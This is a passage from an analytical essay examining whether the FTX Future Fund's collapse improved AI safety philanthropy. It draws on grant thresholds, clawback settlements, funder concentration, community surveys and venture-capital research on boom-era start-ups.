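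Open Philanthropy was in something like the first funder's position. Karnofsky expected its longtermist spending to stay flat or grow, because so many good projects now had no other funder. According to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (October 2023), a shortage of opportunities had previously been the main limit on Open Philanthropy's spending in this area. Even if its grants improved after 2022, as they may well have, that would be weak evidence that the collapse helped AI safety.

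### Could dropping the weaker projects have raised the total?

Cutting from eight projects to four raises the total value only if at least one of the dropped projects does harm or gets in the way of better ones. A single project can be enough if it is very harmful. If the project the funder rated at 3 units actually does 16 units of harm, and the other three dropped projects do 15 units of good between them, dropping all four gains one unit.

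AI safety projects can do harm. The LTFF gave $40,000 to help Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid turn their research on steering language models into academic papers. Zhang and colleagues thought the research was good, but they worried that better steering would make AI systems more commercially useful and so speed up the development of more powerful ones. The fund's managers had often found it hard to decide on such projects and said they were still working out how to do so. When someone asked for assurances that the LTFF would not fund work that did more harm than good, several managers replied that they could give no strong assurances.

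But a higher bar is a poor filter for this kind of harm. The steering project was technically strong and got its money after the collapse. The grants in the table that the fund would drop first, such as a Spanish translation or a trip to a conference, look mostly harmless. Research that changes what AI systems can do is more likely to be important and more likely to be dangerous, so it may well rank above them. The LTFF also had a policy of refusing projects it expected to be harmful overall, however much money it had.

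Perhaps the harm is spread across the whole field, as the Lightcone writer who doubted the value of making it grow seems to have feared. Suppose every project carries the same expected harm, which the funder has left out of its figures. The four dropped projects appear to be worth 18 units in total, or an average of 4.5 each, so dropping them helps only if the harm is more than 4.5 units per project. In that case the four projects that the funder keeps, which appear to be worth an average of 8.5, are worth less than 4 on average, which is less than half of what the funder supposes. Someone who believes this should probably want a different way of choosing grants more than a smaller budget.

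The argument that weak projects crowd out better ones is more plausible. Weak projects take up time that better projects need, including the funder's. Open Philanthropy accounted for this in its rule for tier 5, since a grant that is barely worth its money isn't worth making if it also takes a week to investigate. Supervisors' time is scarce too. One of Zhang's typical borderline applicants works with a fairly prominent safety researcher who likes the proposed project, but the fund's managers don't. If the researcher would otherwise have supervised someone more capable, turning down the grant may do some good.

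To justify the cut in the example, this effect would have to make the four remaining projects over 50 per cent better on average. That might happen if all eight projects depended on the same two or three mentors. It seems much less likely for people working alone on their own stipends, who made up a good part of the LTFF's borderline cases.

Alternatively, people on weak projects may have moved to better ones once their grants ended. Some probably did, and others left the field, but nobody seems to have counted either group.

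### What became of the grants?

The best starting point is an outside evaluation from before the boom. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up what had happened to grants from two LTFF rounds at least two years after the fund made them.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
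| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 17 projects with enough information to judge, 11 (65 per cent) did at least as well as expected. If all six unknown projects failed, the figure falls to 48 per cent. Sempere relied mostly on brief internet searches and left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest. He followed up with some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing and found that their work was unpublished or hard to find.

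Sempere found the success rate disappointing at first, but thought it might be about right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few big successes. He also noticed that people who had already done similar work did significantly better. The higher bar favoured these applicants, which supports the idea that it raised the success rate. But if the field funds only experienced people, it depends on newcomers being able to gain experience unpaid.

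Nobody seems to have published a similar evaluation of the LTFF's 2022 grants, or any systematic evaluation of the Future Fund's. There are only individual cases, most of them picked by the fund managers who made the grants.

The clearest success is MATS, the mentoring programme for new safety researchers, which received $316,000 from the LTFF in June 2022. It grew into one of the field's main training programmes, with far more applicants than places. Another apparent success is research on sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding interpretable features inside a language model. By spring 2024 the LTFF had been paying Logan Smith for about two years, so its support probably began during the boom. It also funded Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the group's main paper. Zhang believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the LTFF had paid for this kind of work.

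Even this case is disputed. Zhang, who isn't an expert in the field, thought the sparse autoencoder work by the independent researchers and by Anthropic was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. A senior safety researcher who saw a draft strongly disagreed about the independent work. This person thought the independent paper, unlike Anthropic's from about the same time, didn't contain enough evidence for other researchers to build on. Zhang found the objection plausible but couldn't settle it.

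Zhang's opinion of another grant changed as money became scarce. In February 2022 the LTFF gave $200,000 to the three founders of Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events. Zhang felt shaky about the grant when he recommended it, but later felt "really good about it" because the team worked well and fast. By June 2023 he was less sure, because the loss of so much funding meant that $200,000 was now worth much more to other projects, though the team was still doing at least as well as he had expected. He was also unsure what to make of $71,000 for advice on US regulation of prediction markets, though he still thought it had been a good bet.

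The Atlas Fellowship is the best-known disappointment. Its closing letter reportedly mentioned programmes that had less impact than expected. Other projects closed before anyone could tell whether they worked. *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* describes an organisation that used Future Fund money to introduce AI researchers to safety. It started in July 2022, conducted interviews and piloted a survey, then wound down after about six months as the money ran out. Because it closed after losing a funder it couldn't immediately replace, its closure is not evidence about the quality of its work.

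These cases can't give a success rate. Zhang and colleagues warned that the grants they highlighted were probably unrepresentative of their average grant, and certainly of their marginal one. The recorded failures are a biased sample too, because people whose projects fizzle out rarely write a retrospective.

Good results from later grants don't help the argument much either. In the year after the collapse, the LTFF gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 for computing time. He and his co-authors found that models trained on easy tasks to judge whether an answer follows instructions don't reliably do so on hard ones. A higher threshold can't have been the reason for this very cheap success, because any application that scores above 2.9 would also have passed at 2.0. Raising the threshold only removes grants, so if the fund's choices improved in some other way, its managers must have assessed applications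 better.

### Did the managers assess applications better?

There are a few signs that grants improved. Zhang and colleagues report that the fund's managers wrote far more for the public than in earlier years, including about borderline grants and about applicants who had looked better than they were. This writing was partly a way of raising money. The managers also became stricter about research into the internal workings of AI models because other funders and employers were now paying for it, and it is good practice to consider what others will fund.

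In other respects the managers worked much as before. They voted to approve a $99,330 grant for websites and other online services for the AI safety community, which the manager who had investigated it strongly supported and two others doubted met the bar. Zhang defended this with a rule he had already set out in January 2021. He said the fund should lean towards grants that one manager loves and the rest feel neutral about, because these are more likely to be big successes. He may be right, but the fund was using the same rule when it had much less money.

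Some decisions were still quick after FTX collapsed. Oliver Habryka considered giving $22,000 to support meetups for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. He was confused about what relationship such groups should have with a longtermist funder, but mostly decided to go ahead without resolving the question because the grant was small. That was sensible, and it would have been equally sensible in 2021, before the collapse.

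Habryka's write-ups also show how hard it is to judge safety research. He had engaged little with the central ideas of Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical work on alignment, so he recommended $100,000 for it mainly because other people spoke well of it. He was unenthusiastic about Alexander Turner's research directions, but thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the LTFF had made in recent years. Turner had produced more insight from those directions than Habryka expected. These are reasonable ways to make decisions under uncertainty, but another competent grantmaker could have turned down both researchers.

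Most of the remaining judgments come from people with a stake in the answer. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), Asya Bergal, the departing chair of the fund (LTFF), wrote that she had no particular reason to think the quality of its grantmaking had declined, even though the number of grants had risen nearly eightfold since 2020. If she was right, there was less damage to undo when funding shrank, at least at the LTFF. Open Philanthropy was more reserved. In a statement published by EA Funds, which runs the LTFF and its sister funds, it said the funds had reasonable processes and had often supported valuable projects that it hadn't come across itself. But it warned donors not to read its matching money as a strong endorsement.

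The charity Giving What We Can was more independent. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), its researchers recommended the LTFF as a top-rated fund, partly because of the quality of the fund's applicants. When they evaluated a similar fund run by Longview Philanthropy that year, they read internal documents and the reasoning behind a selection of grants. Such material can show whether a funder thinks clearly, but not what the grantees achieved. A new Transformative AI Fund with different managers has since replaced the LTFF, and Giving What We Can doesn't think its earlier conclusion applies to the new fund.

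The LTFF could provide much better evidence from its own files. It has scores for its 2022 applications, so someone could compare the results of grants that scored between 2.0 and 2.5 with those that scored higher, without telling the assessors which were which. If the lower group achieved almost nothing, the field lost very little when the threshold first rose. If it achieved nearly as much as the rest, the fund had been turning away good work. The fund published examples from either side of the threshold in *Hypothetical grants that the Long-Term Future Fund narrowly rejected* (2023) and *The Grant Decision Boundary* (2024), but it fictionalised them to protect applicants, so outsiders can't look up what happened next. At about 20 grants a month, the lower group would contain some 50 or 60 projects, which should be feasible to assess, since Sempere evaluated 23 by himself.

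## What harm did the contraction do?

When the Future Fund failed, grantees still waiting for their money lost income they had planned around, and those who had already received theirs didn't know whether they were allowed to spend it.

### Unpaid promises and frozen money

In November 2022, Open Philanthropy invited applications from stranded grantees, including people who had never received some or all of their grant and people who had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors or depositors. It hadn't worked out how to treat requests from the second group, and told applicants not to assume it would fund them. A single failed payment could leave several people short, because some grantees had planned to pass on part of their money. Stern explained that people waiting for that money could also apply.

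According to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, the Future Fund had earmarked $30 million for AI safety. It had committed $20 million to AI by June 2022, but no published figure shows how much of either sum reached grantees. PYMNTS (2023), relaying a Reuters report, describes one researcher, Korbinian Kettnaker, who had to drop out of his doctorate after losing promised funding, though he may not have been working on AI safety.

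Court and official documents, together with the recipients' own statements, give some idea of the money at risk after it had been paid.

| Recipient | Money from FTX | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures, American charity | $22.5 million | Repaid in a settlement |
| Effective Ventures, British charity | $4.2 million | Repaid in a settlement |
| Center for AI Safety | at least $6.5 million | FTX sought a subpoena |
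| Lightcone | about $4 million | FTX's estate rejected a settlement offer |

The two Effective Ventures charities paid a combined $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*. The American share in the table is that total minus the British share. The charities housed CEA, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, among others, so only part of the money was related to AI safety.

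The British charity still held £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money when the exchange failed, roughly what it later paid back. According to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the trustees ring-fenced the money and obtained a "Defence Against Money Laundering" from the National Crime Agency, which protects people who have to deal with property that may come from crime. The regulator opened a statutory inquiry in December 2022 and closed it 17 months later, having found that the trustees acted diligently and quickly. Even a charity that handled the crisis well had to leave money idle, take legal advice and answer a regulator's questions.

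When a charity has to return money it has already spent, someone else has to provide it. Effective Ventures said that all the settlement money came either from FTX originally or from donors who knew about and supported this use. It did not say how much came from each. Whatever the other donors contributed went to FTX's creditors instead of to new charitable work.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, was still dealing with the bankruptcy almost a year after the collapse. In October 2023 FTX asked a Delaware court for a subpoena to obtain information about its $6.5 million in payments to the group and any contracts, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). That sum is nearly a third of what the Future Fund had committed to AI by June 2022. The request doesn't establish that the group owed anything,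 but it would be reckless to plan around that much money while lawyers are asking about it.

Lightcone, by its own account, had spent almost all of its FTX grants on their intended work before the exchange failed. It offered the estate a large part of its cash and other assets, worth more than the FTX money it had neither spent nor legally committed when the exchange failed. The estate rejected the offer without making a counter-offer. If an estate demands the full sum from a group in this position, the group would in effect have to repay it with other people's donations.

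### Who lost their funding?

A solvent funder that has to halve its spending can drop its weakest projects. Bankruptcy cuts off all of a funder's projects at once, including the strong ones, while other funders' weak projects continue.

If the two funders in the earlier example plan a joint cut of half, they can keep the best four of their eight projects, and the total falls from 52 units to 34. If the second funder instead goes bankrupt and nobody rescues its grantees, only the first funder's 24 units remain. Of the 28 units lost in the bankruptcy, 18 are due to having less money and 10 to losing the wrong projects.

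The first funder could recover those 10 units by dropping its two weakest projects and adopting the second funder's two best, but that would break its own promises. Open Philanthropy had ruled that out, so it had to rescue people mostly with money it had not yet promised.

The harm to grantees also depended on when they were paid. Suppose two equally good researchers each win $100,000 in the summer of 2022. One receives it all at once, while the other receives half and expects the rest in December. When FTX fails, the second loses $50,000 because of the payment schedule. If the first has been frugal and still has $60,000 in the bank, they have to worry about that money and perhaps set it aside for creditors. A researcher who had spent everything would have no money left to set aside, though spending it was not complete protection, as Lightcone discovered. So even if the collapse taught grantees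 to be thrifty, it put those who were already thrifty at a disadvantage.

In one documented rescue, Open Philanthropy recommended $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland to research how neural networks generalise, meaning how they perform on examples outside their training data. The money came through the call for people affected by the Future Fund's collapse, and Open Philanthropy classed the work under risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy thought the project deserved support even as it was raising its bar for funding, which is fairly good evidence that the collapse had stranded worthwhile work. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the staff may have been more lenient with people in trouble through no fault of their own.

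Open Philanthropy also recommended $753,162 for former Future Fund grantees who needed help with a career transition, which would support about 20 people at the LTFF's average grant of about $37,000. Open Philanthropy recorded grants to organisations separately, so its total support was larger. But the AI Safety Field Building Hub had to close.

Nonlinear, a small AI safety organisation, announced emergency funding two days after the bankruptcy filing, and a job-matching service for affected grantees followed about a week later. But the disruption also seems to have affected people with grants from other funders. In early December a forum user asked why the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund of the LTFF, appeared to have stopped paying grants it had already approved.

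Grantees who lost FTX funding had to decide what to do before the main remaining funder had settled its own plans. In November, Open Philanthropy could not say whether its higher bar would reduce support for many projects or relatively few. Researchers without savings to cover their rent while they waited had to start looking for other jobs, however good their work was.

### Dependence on one funder

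Open Philanthropy's rescue kept good projects alive, but it also left more of the field dependent on Good Ventures, which Todd estimated in January 2025 provided over half of the field's philanthropic money. Many organisations got 80 per cent of their budget from Good Ventures and would lose all of that if it stopped funding them. An organisation with two funders providing 40 per cent each might be able to keep its core staff after losing one, while it looked for a replacement.

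Good Ventures did change its mind about some areas in 2024. It planned to leave a handful of "sub-causes" that amounted to less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking, and to stop expanding into new causes by default. Todd's list of what had lost funding included many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether digital minds could have moral status, many think tanks outside the United States, and organisations linked to the rationalist community, such as LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. (Rationalists, in this sense, are a loose community interested in clear reasoning, and they were among the first people to worry about AI risk.)

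The five per cent is a share of Good Ventures' overall giving, so a sub-cause with no other large funder could still lose nearly all its funding. Open Philanthropy apologised to grantees for the unwelcome surprise and called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophes.

Good Ventures made these withdrawals because it wanted to concentrate on a manageable number of strategies that its leaders believed in. They weren't part of the contraction, since Good Ventures was not short of money and planned to keep increasing its giving. Moskovitz wrote on the forum that he spent some energy on nearly every cause he funded, and that this was harder when he lacked conviction.

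FTX's collapse removed a funder that might have stepped in when another withdrew. Suppose each funder has a 20 per cent chance of abandoning a particular kind of work. The chance that nobody will fund it is then 20 per cent with one funder, but only 4 per cent with two who decide independently. The Future Fund and Open Philanthropy drew on the same community and had similar views, so their decisions would not have been independent and the benefit of having both would have been smaller.

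Moskovitz had hoped for more funders. He wrote that when FTX appeared "it felt like plurality was happening", and that he became fixated on the shortage of funders again once FTX had gone. A commenter replied that two funders had never been enough. Moskovitz agreed, but said he had seen FTX as a sign of momentum and no longer felt that more funders would follow.

Some of the harm had other causes. Habryka had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a system meant to let donors other than Jaan Tallinn distribute money to important causes. Open Philanthropy declined to fund the development of either, and he thought it had also discouraged him from working on them. Another commenter thought it natural for Tallinn to fund such projects, since a system that relied on Open Philanthropy's money would not be very independent of it. Habryka replied that he had wanted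 money to build and run the system, not money to give away. Moskovitz accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time.

Open Philanthropy was already the dominant funder in 2020, before the Future Fund existed, and FTX's money was available for only nine months. The collapse therefore did not create the field's dependence on one foundation. But far more people were working on AI safety by the end of 2022, so the careers of many more people depended on that foundation's decisions.

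Good Ventures partly reversed course in October 2025. Open Philanthropy reported that it was again open to funding work on digital minds, and to considering a wider range of grants for right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas. The change came too late for any group that had closed in the meantime.

### Did unusual projects lose out?

A funder with little money may prefer projects that are easy to explain and unlikely to embarrass it. An odd project takes longer to assess, and if it fails, the funder has to explain why it turned down something safer.

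The LTFF made a related complaint in late 2024. It argued that most large funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, that many supported only narrow, well-established kinds of research, and that many were too worried about publicity to support controversial work. It presented itself as one of the few funders where someone with a small or "weirder" project could apply at any time. The LTFF was trying to raise money, so it had a reason to make its competitors look timid. But its description fits Good Ventures' withdrawals fairly well, because several of the areas Good Ventures left were politically awkward or hard to explain to outsiders.

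Neither piece of evidence shows that a shortage of money caused the caution. Good Ventures narrowed its giving while it had plenty to spend, and large minimum grants have more to do with how many staff a funder has. The contraction probably hurt unusual projects mainly by removing the Future Fund as an alternative. Its more than 100 regrantors had given odd proposals many chances to find somebody who liked them, though weak projects could get funded the same way.

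Coefficient Giving has since estimated that the opportunities it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant it makes with Good Ventures' money, which gives a rough measure of what one large funder misses. If that is right, another $10 million from an independent donor could do as much good as $20 million to $50 million more from Good Ventures. The Future Fund would not have spent all its money on such opportunities, but its loss made them harder to fund.

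A source of money can quickly become important, as the LTFF did. In January 2022 there were serious discussions about closing it and letting another organisation take over its work. Nearly three years later it was still operating, and many of the proposed replacements had never appeared. But it was a small backstop. The fund estimates that $1 million pays for about ten people for a year.

Independent money also matters in AI safety because the companies building advanced AI employ many of the field's technical researchers in their safety teams. As the LTFF pointed out, someone who hopes to work for one of these companies may be slower to criticise it. Philanthropy can pay people who are free to criticise them. FTX's money would not have been fully independent, however, because FTX had invested about $500 million in Anthropic. A researcher funded by FTX might have hesitated to criticise a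 company in which the funder owned a large stake.

### Trust and morale

In December 2022, Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* asked 1,312 people in effective altruism about the crisis. Respondents rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower (0.54 on a ten-point scale) than they remembered it being at the start of November. The survey's other findings included:

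| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Had concerns about the movement's central organisations | 58% |
| Had lost substantial trust in its public figures or leaders | 31% |
| Were less likely to associate with effective altruism publicly | 38% |
| Thought the community had responded well so far | 47% |
| Reported substantial short-term harm to their mental health | 13% |

Rethink Priorities described the fall in satisfaction as significant but small. One reader objected that averages on scales like this rarely fall outside the range from about 7 to 9.5. On that view, half a point is over a fifth of the usual range. Although 13 per cent is a small share, it amounts to about 170 respondents.

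The survey probably overstates the damage among people working on AI safety. Rethink Priorities found that respondents who rated longtermist causes more highly tended to be less concerned and to think the community had responded better. But people who had already left were unlikely to answer, and people upset by the crisis may have been either more or less inclined to take part, so the survey could be wrong in either direction.

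A year later, satisfaction was lower again. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on community health survey results*, report an average of 6.77 from 398 people, compared with 6.99 just after the collapse. By then FTX was one of many complaints. Of those who gave reasons for dissatisfaction, 13 per cent rated FTX as very important, while 22 per cent said the same of how the community chose its causes. Some of them thought the community paid too much attention to AI.

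The follow-up also shows that memories of this period are unreliable. People who had answered both surveys remembered their satisfaction after the collapse as 6.9, but had recorded 7.4 at the time. They may have been thinking of a low point some months later, when more information had come out.

People's reported behaviour suggests more damage to the movement's name than to its work. Moss and colleagues found that 31 per cent had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. Only 4 per cent had stopped working on all such projects, and 3 per cent had stopped donating. The field loses very little when an AI safety researcher drops the label but keeps doing the same research.

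Recruitment and donations fell. New pledges through Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give away part of their income, were about 70 per cent lower in 2023 than in 2022. The effective altruism newsletter went from gaining about 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150. By September 2023, EA Funds had roughly 20 per cent fewer monthly donors than a year earlier, which affected AI safety directly because the LTFF raised money there. These figures don't show how much of the decline was due to disgust at the fraud, smaller outreach budgets or donors' own losses, and 80,000 Hours saw no comparable decline. Interest in AI safety research also persisted, since applications to the LTFF kept rising.

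Losing some of that trust may have been healthy. Several of the movement's leaders had praised or worked closely with Bankman-Fried, so it was reasonable to trust their judgement less afterwards. Rosenfeld had worried before the collapse that too many people deferred to too few. It was worse for the field if people also stopped trusting colleagues who had done nothing wrong, or spent months of research time arguing about leadership.

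### Fraud or a shortage of money?

A defender of the argument can reply that many of these harms had little to do with having less money. FTX had stolen from its customers and then stopped paying without warning. An honest funder that decided to halve its budget could have kept its existing promises, told grantees a year in advance and ended its weakest projects first.

The reply is right about some of the harms.

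| Harm | Could an orderly reduction have avoided it? |
|---|---|
| Unpaid grants | Yes |
| Frozen money, clawbacks and settlements | Yes |
| Good projects stranded because FTX had funded them | Mostly |
| Damage to trust and reputation | Mostly |
| Worthwhile projects that fell below the higher bar | No |
| Greater dependence on Good Ventures | Only if the funder kept giving |

In the example with two funders, an orderly reduction would have saved 10 of the 28 lost units. The other 18 would still have been lost. Nobody has the figures to divide the losses from the real collapse in the same way.

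Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024 suggest that even a solvent funder finds it hard to make cuts in an orderly way. The withdrawals affected less than 5 per cent of its grantmaking, and grantees heard about them before the public announcement, but Open Philanthropy still had to apologise for the surprise. But nobody asked those grantees to return money they had already spent.

The settlements should be considered separately because the money went to the bankrupt estate, whose creditors included customers FTX had robbed. If everyone's losses count, the $26.8 million from Effective Ventures wasn't purely a harm, though the legal costs and months of uncertainty helped almost no one. If the question is only whether AI safety gained, any part of the repayment that would have funded safety work is a loss.

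The reply is most useful as advice to a funder considering a planned cut, who can avoid most of the damage that a bankruptcy does. It doesn't successfully defend the strong form of the argument, which is about the collapse that actually happened. The gains from that collapse would have to outweigh the broken promises and the fraud, as well as the good work that went unfunded.

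## Was the loss of money the cause of any improvement?

AI safety funding had four shocks in about a year. Falling technology shares shrank the fortunes of donors outside FTX during 2022. In November, FTX's money disappeared, and evidence of fraud at the exchange began to come out. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. Any of the four could have made funders choosier or grantees more careful, so higher standards in 2023 than in 2021 are not enough to show that the loss of money caused the improvement.

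| Possible cause | What it would explain | What could tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of FTX's money | A higher bar, fewer grants, cheaper events | Fields that shared the scandal but didn't depend on FTX |
| Exposure of fraud | Checks on donors, stronger boards, less showy spending | Reforms at organisations that had plenty of money |
| Fall in technology shares | A higher bar at Open Philanthropy | What Open Philanthropy did before FTX failed, when the shares had already fallen |
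| ChatGPT | More and better applicants, so stiffer competition | Fields that lost FTX's money but gained little from ChatGPT |

Comparisons between fields look the most promising. Global health depended far less on FTX than AI safety did. Biosecurity, the effort to prevent pandemics and biological attacks, shared the scandal and lost the same funder, but ChatGPT gave few people a new reason to work on it. If a reform appeared in AI safety and biosecurity but not in global health, the lost money was probably the cause. If it appeared only in AI safety, the cause was probably ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have made either comparison properly, which leaves cruder evidence about when each change happened and why people said they made it.

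### Falling shares, fraud and ChatGPT

The fall in Meta's shares alone would probably have raised Open Philanthropy's bar for grants somewhat. It cut Moskovitz's fortune by about $9 billion in the year before FTX failed. Open Philanthropy's planning assumed it would spend 5.5 to 8 per cent of its capital a year, with 30 to 50 per cent of that going to longtermist work. At those rates, losing $9 billion means $150 million to $360 million a year less for longtermist work. By comparison, the Future Fund committed roughly $160 million to $210 million to all its causes in total. The estimate of Open Philanthropy's lost spending is probably too high, because it treats Moskovitz's entire fortune as Open Philanthropy's capital. The comparison also leaves out what FTX's founders might have given in later years, which could have been far more.

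The timing suggests that FTX's failure mattered more than the decline in Moskovitz's wealth. His wealth had fallen over a year, but Open Philanthropy announced its pause the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the LTFF kept its old threshold until the same month. Karnofsky also gave other funders' losses as a reason for the higher bar.

A scandal should change different things from a loss of money. Embarrassment about fraud gives people a reason to look into their donors and avoid spending that looks bad, whether or not they are short of cash. The end of the student stipends fits this pattern. Open Philanthropy dropped them mainly to spare organisers from having to defend them, and Good Ventures was planning to increase its giving that year, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the decision very well. FTX may have made the stipends harder to defend, but Rosenfeld had objected to this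 kind of spending before the fraud became public.

The LTFF's threshold, on the other hand, changed with the fund's finances. It peaked ten months after the scandal, when the fund was running out of cash, and then fell. Shame about FTX would not have varied with the fund's bank balance, so this is good evidence that scarcity raised the threshold. It is equally good evidence that the effect was temporary.

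The cause of other changes is harder to identify. The cost per attendee at EA Global fell by about a fifth in a year. Its organisers at CEA had lost a major funder, belonged to a movement with a damaged reputation, and relied on another funder that had raised its bar for grants. Each of these gave them a reason to choose cheaper catering.

ChatGPT could have improved grants without anybody losing money, because public interest could have brought funders more good projects to choose from. Suppose a funder has ten possible projects, worth 10 units, 9 units, and so on down to 1, and can afford four. The best four are worth 8.5 units on average. If public interest brings in ten more projects of the same quality, the funder can choose two worth 10 and two worth 9, which raises the average to 9.5 on the same budget.

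Something like this did happen at the LTFF, which received more applications, and more good ones, after ChatGPT appeared. But ChatGPT can't have caused the whole increase. Applications had already doubled between late 2021 and 2022, before its release, and some of the good applicants in 2023 were presumably people FTX would otherwise have funded. The fund could separate these groups fairly easily by asking applicants when they became interested in AI safety and who had funded them before.

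### Was a correction already under way?

The argument depends on the assumption that standards would have stayed low if the money had kept coming. In *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (December 2025), jenn argued that the collapse cut short a discussion people had only just begun about what abundant money does to a community built on trust. If that is right, scarcity deserves less credit, because standards might have risen anyway. They might also have risen in a more useful way, since running out of money doesn't teach people how to spend a lot of it well.

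The dates support jenn up to a point. jenn lists seven widely approved posts from March to May 2022, at least five months before the bankruptcy. Five are those by Young, CitizenTen, Rosenfeld, MacAskill and Kuhn. The other two, both from May, are by Theo Hawking, on bad omens in community building, and a writer called Marisa, on the movement's drifting values. But the list has nothing from the summer. On 30 September, Klee asked the Future Fund to slow down, which he probably wouldn't have done if it had obviously slowed down already.

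There is little sign that the criticism had changed how the fund behaved. Beckstead defended its procedures in a public reply in May. The fund's spending figures are ambiguous. It had committed $132 million by its June update, including $31 million of regrants, and $160 million by 1 September. If both totals include regrants, its pace fell from over $1 million a day to less than half that. If the September total leaves them out, the comparable figure for June is $101 million and the pace rose slightly. Even if spending did slow, the cause could have been that year's fall in cryptocurrency prices rather than forum posts. The staff's planned review of regranting might have led to reforms, but they resigned before it could.

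Criticism has little effect when the people who could act on it benefit from the way things are, and when the critics depend on those people. One commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, who had known several wealthy people, said they were wary of insulting Bankman-Fried even after the crash, in case he became influential again. Another thought conversations like this one were overly anxious, doubted that they make people less corruptible, and preferred to adapt to a flood of money once it arrived.

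The stipends are the best counterexample, since Open Philanthropy cited Rosenfeld's critical post when it ended them. But it did so more than two years after he wrote the post. At that speed, criticism made in spring 2022 would have changed the Future Fund's grants in late 2024, after the fund had spent perhaps several hundred million dollars more.

jenn also weakens the case for scarcity from another direction, by quoting the blogger Ozy, who was still criticising effective altruists for showy spending in early 2024. jenn concludes that the bad habits never left. Ozy is only one observer, and was writing about parts of the movement and not AI safety in particular. But if the contraction had reformed the spending culture, this would have been a strange time to have to make the complaint.

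If the critics had persuaded the Future Fund to give more slowly, less money would have reached AI safety before FTX failed. Saving the money would not have been safe either. One of jenn's commenters thought much of it might have survived if people had listened to the economist Philip Trammell, who favours investing philanthropic money to give later. Another replied that the bankrupt estate could have clawed back a lot of it, especially any that was unspent. A correction in 2022 might have improved the grants, but it could not have saved FTX's money.

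### Start-ups that began in a boom

AI safety has had one boom and one bust, which is too few to separate causes. Venture capital, in which investors buy shares in young companies, has had many of both. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first early-stage investment between 1985 and 2004, and recorded what had become of them by the end of 2010. They divided the 80 quarters into 40 active ones, when investors backed many new firms for that period, and 40 less active ones.

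| | Active quarters | Less active quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Average first investment | $5.9 million | $4.3 million |
| Failed | 32% | 18% |
| Reached the stock market | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on reaching it | $376 million | $200 million |
| Citations per patent, for those that reached it | 8.4 | 5.5 |

A high failure rate can mean that investors chose worse firms or that they chose riskier ones, so the failure rates alone don't vindicate critics of easy money. If the firms were simply worse, the few that reached the stock market should also have been worth less. Instead, they were worth nearly twice as much, and other inventors cited their patents more often.

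For every 100 start-ups, the active quarters produced 10 companies worth a total of $3.8 billion on the stock market, and the quieter quarters produced 13 worth $2.6 billion. Investors spent more per start-up in the active quarters, so value per dollar of first investment is a fairer comparison. It was about $6.40 in the active quarters and $6.00 in the quieter ones. The difference could be due to rounding, and the calculation ignores later investments and companies sold privately. But it suggests that investors in a boom got about as much for each dollar as in quieter periods, even though they backed more than twice as many firms.

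Some of the high values came from the internet bubble, when the stock market overvalued nearly everything. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore compared companies that reached the market in the same year, and allowed for their industry, age and revenue. A successful company funded in a fairly busy quarter (the 75th percentile) was still worth $54 million more than one funded in a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th). In a similar comparison, the chance of failure rose from 20 to 35 per cent. Both patterns remained when they left out start-ups funded from 1998 to 2000.

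They also tested whether the money itself changed what investors chose, since exciting but risky technologies might simply attract more money. They used the amount that buyout funds had raised one to two years earlier. Buyout funds purchase established companies, so their fundraising should have little to do with new technology. But it tends to rise along with venture capital fundraising, because pension funds and university endowments tend to decide how much to put into private equity as a whole. Increases in venture investment from this source went with even more failures and even larger successes than the simple comparison had found. So more money does seem to make investors take more risks.

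This supports part of the argument about FTX. If the same thing happens in AI safety, a boom produces more failed grants, and a contraction should raise the success rate. But the contraction would also remove some of the biggest successes, and a funder who looked only at the failures would think things had improved. In a related theoretical paper, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explain that investors who expect money to be scarce later avoid novel firms that will need more funding before they can prove themselves. A grantmaker in 2023 had the same reason to avoid a strange research project that would need a second and third year of funding.

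They also found that the same investors changed what they backed as the market heated up, but only the experienced ones, with at least five investments in the previous two years, had clearly larger successes from investments made in the boom. The rest had the extra failures without much larger successes to make up for them. The Future Fund met that definition of experience within weeks, since it made 262 grants and investments in four months. But it had not yet seen how any of them turned out, which is presumably the part of experience that helps. Open Philanthropy had been making grants for years, so it was a better candidate for taking risks when money was plentiful.

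The comparison with venture capital is loose. Investors in a failed start-up lose their stake, while a bad safety project can also do harm. Investors can also see fairly clearly from stock-market value who was right, and AI safety has no similar measure. A good founder rejected by one venture fund can try many others, even in a bad year, but safety researchers had far fewer funders to apply to after November 2022.

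### When the medical research budget doubled

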